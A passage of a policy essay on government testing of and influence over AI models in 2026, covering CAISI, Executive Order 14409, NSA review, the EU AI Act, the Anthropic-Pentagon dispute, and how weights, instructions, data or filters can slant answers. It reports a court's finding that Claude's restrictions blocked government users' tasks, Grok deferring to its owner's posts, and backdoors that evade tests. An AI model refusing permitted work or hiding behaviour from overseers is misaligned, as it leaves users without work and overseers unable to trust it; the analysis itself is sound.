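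CAISI has had an unsettled year since then. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By October it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though many people still use the old one. That month the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. But in June a House committee advanced a bill that would give the centre a basis in law (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*).

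### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, which is online as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a second route to the models:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cyber-defence agency) had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set a threshold.
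2. The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
3. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose.
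4. Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

The benchmark in step 1 covers only hacking and related skills. A model could score well below the threshold and still report a nonexistent missile launcher in a summary for a commander. The order therefore does little to assess the accuracy and calibration that matter for Maven, even if the NSA runs its tests perfectly.

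Step 2 moved the main decision away from CAISI. The Commerce Department's only role under the order is as one of several offices to be consulted. A month before the order, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had called CAISI "the right institutional home" for such testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

The 30 days in step 3 end when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, points out that the public usually waits longer. If the government received a model on 1 March, partners could have it on 31 March, and if they then needed a month, the public would get it at the end of April. Thirty days is the maximum, down from 90 in an earlier draft,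 so a developer that handed over a model for three days would still meet the order's terms.

The order does not define "access", so either a chat window or a full copy of the weights would count. It attaches conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and "use", but leaves their content to the framework.

Even with better access, testing before release would also be limited, because a model's behavior can change afterward. Just Security, a legal journal, compares this testing with drug approval but finds the comparison imperfect, because a drug has a known formula, while a model behaves differently after fine-tuning or when connected to other systems. If the Pentagon tunes a commercial model to refuse fewer requests, tests of the original are weak evidence of how the military version will behave.

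### The August framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August and then declined to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, though an official told Axios this didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" it.

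On 4 August officials went over the framework's text with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Companies that weren't invited still didn't know what it said, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish it baffling and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The text was still unpublished when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know, starting with which models the framework covers.

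Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable because developers can train a model on any test they have seen, and a published list of hacking tasks would help hackers. Those reasons don't apply to the rules on how long the government may keep a model, who may use it and for what purposes, because a company couldn't use those rules to cheat on the benchmark.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anybody can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the consultant Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. That seems right, since Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer. The U.S. government can also download those models and run any test it likes, which gives it fuller access to DeepSeek's models than the public record shows it has to OpenAI's.

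The exclusion is harder to defend for American open models. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can restrict the model the next day, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for open models, which the framework exempts.

AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds that, judging by leaks, the framework seems to leave out many core AI safety concerns. This could be wrong, and the White House could settle the question by publishing the framework.

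### CAISI stops publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings from tests of leading models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

Budd supported the NSA's new role and praised its expertise. He asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and to publish its research "to the extent possible". His main example was CAISI's work on DeepSeek, which described serious security weaknesses and so helped American businesses avoid an unsafe product. He also argued that outside researchers build on what CAISI publishes.

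The letter doesn't seem to have changed anything. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader, it had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House.

Some of CAISI's work still reaches the public through its partners. In October Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses that it developed with the centre. The best of the roughly 30 models Scale tested were right about 67 percent of the time, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models that identified a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. This work is useful, but Scale chose to release it, and Scale sells testing services to governments.

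Some results are arguably better kept secret. If CAISI reported that an unreleased model could break into a certain kind of server, rival states would learn what to steal. This concern applies less to models that are already public, such as DeepSeek. Hackers can test DeepSeek themselves, but a hospital choosing software probably can't, so the hospital loses more when CAISI stops publishing.

### How voluntary is the system?

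In principle, a developer can refuse everything described so far, but events in the summer of 2026 suggest that the leading American companies had much less choice.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Both models left the market entirely, presumably because a company can't easily check every user's nationality. The government then worked with Anthropic on security before the models returned.

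Two weeks later OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, which it had planned to launch openly on 26 June. It gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. OpenAI said publicly that the government had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light", and OpenAI released the model the next day, 13 days later than planned.

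In June, officials were also pressing Meta to submit its models for review (Hale, 2026, *White House calls on Meta to submit AI models for review*). The government had further leverage because it is a large customer of many of these companies.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps add up to licensing even though no single one does. The administration sets the standard, influences who gets a model early and decides when the public may have it, all without a law from Congress. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, fears that a president could use this power to favour a company or a party. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. (Conner wrote this article as well as the one from October, so the two count as one opinion.)

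The article makes a strong case about the effects but a weaker one about the motive. It describes an administration that punishes companies for not complying with its requests, but Anthropic couldn't have broken the voluntary framework in June, because the framework didn't exist until August. The export controls also rest on separate powers, so the promise in step 4 of the order didn't prevent them. The promise therefore protects developers less than it appears to, since a company that declines a review can still be unable to sell its model.

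Other evidence suggests that companies are cooperating voluntarily. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before its release in July, with no public sign of a threat. No company is known to have faced consequences for refusing a review under the framework. The framework also exempts every model with downloadable weights, which would be a significant gap in a licensing system.

For Anthropic and OpenAI, though, the government's approval worked much like a licence that summer. It was worse than a formal licence in one respect, because licensing laws normally require the authority to give reasons and let the applicant appeal, while a company that "volunteers" to delay a model has no decision to appeal. The legal fight over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk began earlier and concerns other powers, but every rival has watched it.

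### The December reports

Reporting in December suggested that the government's role went further. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, 6 December), VandeHei (2026) wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and said the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models".

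VandeHei named no models, dates or reasons in that last sentence, and he attributed the decisions to the administration, not specifically to the NSA. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would count as pulled back, and the delay to GPT-5.6 might count too, so "several" may refer mostly to events that were already public. If it includes models that are not publicly known, the government has been blocking products in secret.

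The reports are more specific about encryption research. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei wrote that they hadn't broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work, and asked the companies to pause.

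A day later, Reuters cited two anonymous sources in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The sources said all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The NSA was also considering other rules. People in the industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies would limit what customers could do with their models in this field, and the agency would see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

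A first look at results would be a new kind of access. The CAISI agreements and the June order concern finished or nearly finished models. This rule would give a spy agency the companies' discoveries before other governments or the people who maintain the affected software see them.

On 8 December, the NSA denied that it was slowing advances in technology and described its work with the companies as a joint defence against foreign spies, in a statement quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). But it did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their cryptography research, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The denial doesn't rule out such a request, because the agency could honestly believe that stopping one dangerous line of research doesn't slow technology as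 a whole.

Not all the companies object. Altman told a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work happens and who sees the results. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans can't. He told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the Reuters sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to read their own work if it is classified.

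Soghoian is probably right about the long run, since anyone could find a mathematical weakness. A delay of a few months could still be useful if software companies use it to replace weak encryption. VandeHei reports that the NSA publicly warned about encryption sooner than the companies had expected, which counts in the agency's favour.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute has an older arrangement that is also voluntary. The institute belongs to the science ministry, a civilian department, and no statute obliges developers to give it models. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had still not given the institute models to test before release, five months after the summit at which they had promised to cooperate.

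Access later improved. In late 2024 the institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both. By September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic said they had given British testers deeper access, with versions that lacked some safeguards and details of how the filters worked. The institute's staff also know how to use fuller access. In Taylor and colleagues' game, investigators retrained the suspect models, although these had been prepared for the experiment.

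British access depends on American companies, and therefore partly on American policy. Conner asks whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. When Axios asked whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, Britain didn't answer and the European Union declined to comment. An export control that bars foreigners from using a model could block British testers unless it exempts them.

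Unlike CAISI and the British institute, the European Commission has a legal power to demand access. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether it has followed the rules, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may then request access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is a connection through which programs send queries to a model.) The Commission can also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

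A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

Under the Act's timetable, the duties of general-purpose model developers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, only four months ago. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act mainly concerned high-risk systems and did not change the enforcement date. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

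Article 92 of the EU AI Act mentions source code but not weights. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" could cover weights, but a developer could argue that it doesn't, since source code is the program that runs a model and weights are the numbers produced by training. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission could examine a version of ChatGPT sold to the European public, but it couldn't use the Act to inspect a targeting system built only for an army.

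| Arrangement | Who gets access | To what | When | Duty on the developer | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI and evaluators from other agencies | Models, often with reduced safeguards | Before and after release | None in law | A count of evaluations, and research until mid-2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | The federal government, with the NSA deciding which models count | "Access", undefined | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None on paper | The order, but not the framework or the threshold |
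| UK AI Security Institute | The institute's staff | Models, some without safeguards | Before and after release | None in law | Some evaluations and research |
| Article 92 of the AI Act | The AI Office and experts it appoints | APIs or other technical means, including source code | On request, with no approval needed before release | Compliance, under threat of a fine | The law, with no duty to publish results |

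The European power is the strongest in law, but it provides access late. The Commission must show a reason for its request, and the Act does not require developers to wait for an evaluation before selling a model. The United States has no comparable statute, but it was the American government that kept a model from the public for 13 days.

### A spy agency as tester

"We want access to all the models," NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba told an industry event in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He didn't name the companies or disclose whether any had supplied an unreleased model. Defense One notes that access could mean using a model through a company's service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving it for security tests of classified networks. None of these clearly involves evaluating the model itself.

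The NSA is running versions of Anthropic's Mythos on an experimental basis, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Defense One. The agency is reportedly using the model to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

The first argument for having an agency like the NSA test AI models is its skill. VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and knowledge to attack the best models and handle an encryption crisis. CAISI's 40 evaluations suggest that the NSA is not the only capable agency, but the NSA has tens of thousands of staff and contractors at its headquarters, while ABC News calls CAISI tiny.

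Secret knowledge also makes for better tests. If a model finds a flaw in a router, civilian testers can check whether anyone has published it. The NSA may also know whether a foreign service is already exploiting the flaw, which would make the finding more urgent. The agency can build test tasks from real attacks that never reached the web, so no developer could have trained on them. It also has experience guarding secrets, which matters because a model with its safeguards removed is a very attractive target for theft.

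The main objection is that an intelligence agency testing a model can benefit from the dangerous abilities it is supposed to judge. If a model turns out to be very good at breaking into networks, that ability is useful to the agency as well as dangerous. The NSA has faced this conflict over ordinary software. In 2017 attackers used a stolen NSA tool, built on a flaw in Microsoft Windows, to lock computers around the world, including those of British hospitals. Former officials told The Washington Post that the agency had used the tool for more than five years before it warned Microsoft about the flaw.

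The 30-day window could create a similar temptation, because the government might hold a hacking model that nobody else outside the developer has. The order calls for limits on "use" during the window, but they are in the unpublished framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA may run the model against a foreign network while officially testing it.

The NSA's own needs did not stop the government from restricting Mythos 5 in June, when export controls cut off parts of the agency from the model. But the Commerce Department made that decision. It is less clear what the NSA's director would do with a finding that could make the agency lose a tool it relied on.

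Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to correct. To take an invented example, suppose the benchmark has 100 equally difficult tasks and a model is "covered" if it completes 60. A model that would succeed 55 percent of the time in the long run has an expected score of 55, with a standard deviation of:

√(100 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 5

Luck alone would then give it a score of 60 or more in about 18 percent of tests. A developer that learns only the verdict can't ask for a second run or show that some of the tasks were faulty, as it might if it could see them. A rival or a newspaper can't find out that a test took place. Errors in the other direction are worse for the public, because a company whose dangerous model narrowly misses the threshold has no reason to complain.

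Kosiba responded to worries about the NSA's own use of AI by saying that a person would always "double-, triple-check" that the agency was complying with the law. That check addresses surveillance rules, and the people doing it would work for the NSA. The agency's expertise is a good reason to have it write the hardest test questions, but a much weaker reason to let its director also decide which models count, since the director's staff are waiting to use them.

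## Who can shape a model's answers

The agencies that test and use AI models may prefer some answers to others, and so may the companies that build them. Independence of outputs is the degree to which a model's answers follow from evidence and not from the wishes of a party able to shape them. Perfect independence would mean:

P(answer | evidence, wishes) = P(answer | evidence)

Put simply, if the evidence stays the same and only the wishes of a powerful party change, the answer should stay the same too. Suppose a model reads a file on a troop build-up and puts the chance of an invasion at 60 percent. Its owner, who wants support for striking first, retunes it, and on the same file it now gives 75 percent. Those 15 points came from the owner. (Retuning can also correct a real error, so a changed answer alone doesn't prove interference.)

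A model's answer can be wrong even when no one has tried to influence it, as when the vision model mistook a cement mixer for a missile launcher. A model tuned to report launchers everywhere would also be right, by luck, at a junction that had one.

Neutrality means not taking sides, which is different from following the evidence. President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike on the school in Minab. A model that gave his account as much weight as the evidence of American Tomahawks would be neutral between the two governments, but it wouldn't be following the evidence.

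### The standard for human analysts

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets written standards for analysis by American intelligence agencies. It dates from 2007, and the current version from 2015. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. Analysts may not shape an assessment to suit an audience or agenda, or let their policy preferences influence their judgement. They must also describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier assessments.

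The directive defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent. Retuning a model so that its estimate rises from 78 to 82 percent would therefore change the word a president reads from "likely" to "very likely."

Most of these rules would also work for a model's answers. The rule about explaining changes seems especially useful because the Pentagon has been replacing the models inside Maven. An officer who got "unlikely" from Claude in spring and "likely" from ChatGPT in autumn should learn whether the answer changed because of new evidence or only because a different company's model produced it.

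The directive also depends on analysts who can notice pressure and object to it. In 2025 The New York Times reported that an aide to the director of national intelligence had sent emails asking for changes to an assessment of Venezuela's links to a criminal gang, so that nobody could use it against the director or the president. The analysts kept their main conclusion. The director later dismissed the acting head of the council that wrote the assessment, and her office said she was fighting politicisation. Whoever was right, the analysts knew what the aide wanted and had it in writing. If someone retuned a model to favour the conclusion the aide wanted, the model's readers would have no such emails.

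### From inspecting a model to changing it

Four parts of a system can change what an officer reads about the road junction.

| Part | Who can usually change it | Possible effect | Evidence of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, or an agency that fine-tunes its own copy | Doubtful vehicles become "launchers" | A different hash |
| Instructions | Whoever runs the platform | The summary leaves out doubts | The old text, if anyone kept it |
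| Data | Whoever controls the store of reports | A dissenting report never reaches the model | Search and deletion logs |
| Filters | The developer or the platform's operator | Answers that mention civilians don't appear | Logs of blocked answers |

Anyone who can alter one of these parts can alter the model's answers, and the case against government access starts from this fact. An agency with a right to inspect a model may start asking for changes to it, and the people who use the model won't be able to tell. On this argument, access granted for safety testing ends with a model that gives the answers its inspectors want.

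The danger that someone will shape a model's answers depends heavily on the kind of access they have. It is low for an evaluator who sends calculations to a developer's server and gets back a probe's score, because the evaluator can't change the weights that officers use. An agency with a full copy of the model can change only that copy. The danger is high when an agency fine-tunes a model, writes its instructions and then distributes it to other departments.

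Inspection could plausibly lead to pressure on the developer. An agency might find that a model rates a programme the agency favours as unlikely to work, call this a bias and ask the developer to fix it. If the same government can delay the model's release, the developer has a good reason to agree. But a large customer can apply that pressure without inspecting anything, by threatening to buy from someone else, so keeping inspectors out would not stop it. Access makes the demands more precise. A buyer who sees only a chat window can demand fewer refusals, while one with gradients and test results can specify which answers should change and check that they did.

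Individual users are badly placed to notice that a model has been retuned. If retuning raised the share of ambiguous vehicles that a model classifies as hostile from 50 to 55 percent, a user would need about 1,560 cases from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change with the usual statistical test. No single officer will keep such a record, but an auditor with both versions could run them on the same cases in an afternoon.

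Publishing a hash of every version's weights, and having an outside body keep the old weights, is therefore a good remedy, because nobody can then swap a model without leaving evidence. The hash shows only that something changed, so an auditor still has to compare the old and new versions' answers. The hash must also cover the instructions and filters, which are much easier to edit than weights. Hashing doesn't help if the model was slanted from the start.

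The argument is strongest against a single body that can inspect a model, delay its release, alter it and use it, but weak against a tester that has read-only access and is not a customer. Such a tester would probably protect independence, because the developer can also alter all four parts and has its own preferences.

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. Its developer, xAI, said the model had no opinion of its own and looked for what the company or Musk might have said. xAI then changed the model's instructions. This behavior matters even if nobody ordered it, and the Pentagon now offers Grok to its staff.

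### The Anthropic dispute

In 2026 the Pentagon used a version of this argument against the AI developer Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million.

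Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. They prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could select a target and launch the strike by itself. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" (many news reports give it as "all lawful purposes"). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with Americans' data.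 The department held that the law already set the limits and that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply-chain risk. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply essential goods, to obtain Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that the company is both dangerous and indispensable.

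Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days. On 4 March Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here" about the latest contract draft.

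Michael had also written the four-page memo that justified the designation. In it he warned that the department would be running a black box that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors", and that Anthropic could change the model's behaviour in the middle of a war.

### Two rulings on one company's influence

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because each law has its own route for appeals. The courts reached opposite results.

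| | Lin's ruling, 27 August | Appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Anthropic's influence | None over a delivered model | Continues through each new version |
| Why Hegseth acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
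| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin relied on evidence, which the government had not contradicted, that a delivered Claude model is static and cannot drift, and that Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its remaining argument was about "trust", and Lin treated its complaints about Anthropic's statements to the press as evidence of illegal retaliation. She also asked why agencies were working with Anthropic on its Mythos model if they feared sabotage.

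The ruling didn't restore Claude's place in the Pentagon. On 3 September Michael announced that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk under the 2018 law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

The appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, had declined in April to suspend that designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. It also asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The law firm Jones Walker thought the technical case for the designation would collapse if the judges read the evidence as Lin had.

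In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. One of those users was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic said it had no back door or kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that the company shapes every new version in training, and that the department can't rely on models "trapped in amber".

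Michael also saw an earlier episode as a sign that Anthropic might cut off its software. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, and Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to that use of Claude.

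The judges disagreed about the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 law covers anyone who might sabotage a product, add unwanted functions out of malice, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control, with no bad motive needed, so the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". That quotation is in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the surrounding words limited "manipulate" to subversive and deceptive acts, and that openly enforcing a contract was neither. Courthouse News reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

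Both courts are right about the technology. Anthropic has no control over a model it has delivered, but it has a lot of control over the next one. OpenAI, Google and xAI are in the same position, so they could all qualify as risks on the majority's account of influence. Anthropic differed from them by stating two limits and refusing to remove them. Open limits are the easiest kind of influence for a buyer to deal with, because the buyer can test for refusals or choose another product. A company that wanted to slant intelligence summaries would be unlikely to disclose that in a contract.

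The Pentagon's better argument is that a replacement model might refuse a task its predecessor performed, and officers might discover this during an operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of such a failure. The department can reduce that risk by keeping the old version until it has tested the new one. Lin noted that the department already controls when new models go into use.

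But Lin was too optimistic about testing. She wrote that the government had offered nothing to show that its tests would miss a vulnerability planted by Anthropic. That was a fair point about the evidence in court, but a backdoor can pass ordinary tests, and skilled investigators have often failed to identify a model that was hiding something. Michael's worry about hidden biases was reasonable, but he had no good reason to confine it to Anthropic.

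On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The panel had considered any error over notice harmless because Anthropic later got the Pentagon's materials, responded and lost. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe different threats. Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases, and Morse expects it to rehear this case too (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November.

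A win for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin stressed that the department is free to choose its suppliers, and by September it was moving the last of its classified work to rivals such as OpenAI and xAI. The rulings matter more for the next company that refuses the Pentagon's demands. In her dissent, Henderson described that company's choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

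The dispute supports the objection that a customer can pressure a developer without access to a model's internals. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Claude, by which he meant the right to use it. There is no published evidence that he asked Anthropic to change Claude's conclusions about any country or event. Still, a developer that has watched the dispute may be slower to refuse such a request.

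### Neutrality by order

The administration had already set conditions on models' answers in July 2025, when Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of an ideology to exclude is diversity, equity and inclusion.

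The order responded to a real problem. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers because the company had tuned it for diversity without allowing for history. The order's truth-seeking principle is close to Directive 203, and it is sensible to allow judgements that users can see, since readers can discount a slant they know about. Suppliers can comply by disclosing their instructions and test results, and the order directs officials to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

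The order's weakness is that the customer decides what counts as ideology. An official who dislikes the subject of discrimination might see an accurate description of the evidence as partisan, and a supplier that could lose its contract has an incentive to guess what the official wants. A developer could also technically comply by removing one side's slant and leaving the other's. The order lets agencies make exceptions for national security systems, where a slanted answer could do the most harm.

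Hegseth went further in his January 2026 AI strategy memo. He rejected models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and asked for objectivity tests to guide purchases. In the same passage, he called for models without usage limits on lawful military work. Three days later, he told an audience at SpaceX that the department's AI would operate "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications".

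A model's truthfulness and the limits on its use are separate matters. A model that misreports casualties to please a political movement fails Directive 203. A contract that forbids autonomous strikes doesn't affect whether the model correctly identifies a truck. An officer could want both a truthful model and no limits on its use, but removing the limits won't make it more truthful. Hegseth's objectivity tests could help if they check for bias in every direction, including in the Pentagon's favor, and if outsiders can see the questions.

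### What CAISI measured in DeepSeek

The US government has published one measurement of state influence on models' answers. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Among other things, it found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

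That large difference is useful to an analyst thinking of using DeepSeek to summarise reports on Taiwan. The ratio doesn't show how likely any one answer is to contain these narratives, because a rise from 2 to 8 percent and one from 20 to 80 percent are both fourfold. It also doesn't show how the narratives got into the model. DeepSeek may have trained them in, since Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The model could also have learned them from censored Chinese web pages, in which case the state shaped the answers without changing the model's weights directly.

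The administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, but it did not call for a matching test of American models on U.S. government claims. A fair comparison would include both tests. For the second, testers could ask models who fired the missiles at Minab and count how many repeat Trump's first answer. CAISI is no longer publishing, and it would be in an awkward position to publish that result if it were. University researchers could run such a test on DeepSeek's downloadable models, and on American ones through ordinary accounts.

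### When a model agrees with its teacher

Suppose an intelligence agency trains a model on 20 years of its own assessments. The agency's analysts then conclude that a country is hiding a weapons programme. They give the model the same reports they used, and its output matches their conclusion. The director tells the president that two reviews, one human and one by AI, reached the same conclusion.

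The president has heard from only one source, because the model learned from the agency which informants to trust, which purchases look suspicious and how to interpret gaps in the evidence. If the agency has always taken missing records as a sign of concealment, the model will probably do the same. Treating the model's agreement as separate confirmation therefore counts the agency's judgment twice. This is hard to notice because the model may never have been given the new assessment and can explain its reasons in its own words.

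Suppose the claim has a 60 percent chance of being true. The table uses invented rates of agreement to compare the agency's model with an outside reviewer who has different habits.

| | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Chance the claim is true after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the agency's work | 90% | 85% | 61% |
| Outside reviewer | 80% | 30% | 80% |

The model's agreement raises the chance that the assessment is correct by about one percentage point. Its disagreement would be more informative, lowering the chance to 50 percent, because a model that nearly always sides with the agency would have found an objection that the agency itself would normally accept. Such a model can still help catch an assessment that departs from the agency's usual reasoning without explanation, but it can't show whether the usual reasoning is sound.

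The agency could get closer to a second opinion by using a model that wasn't trained on its judgements and giving it the raw reports without the draft conclusion. It could also ask the model to make the best case for the opposite view, in line with the directive's rule on alternatives. The reports would still come from the agency's own collectors, so the model would also lack any source they missed.

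### Preferences planted by insiders

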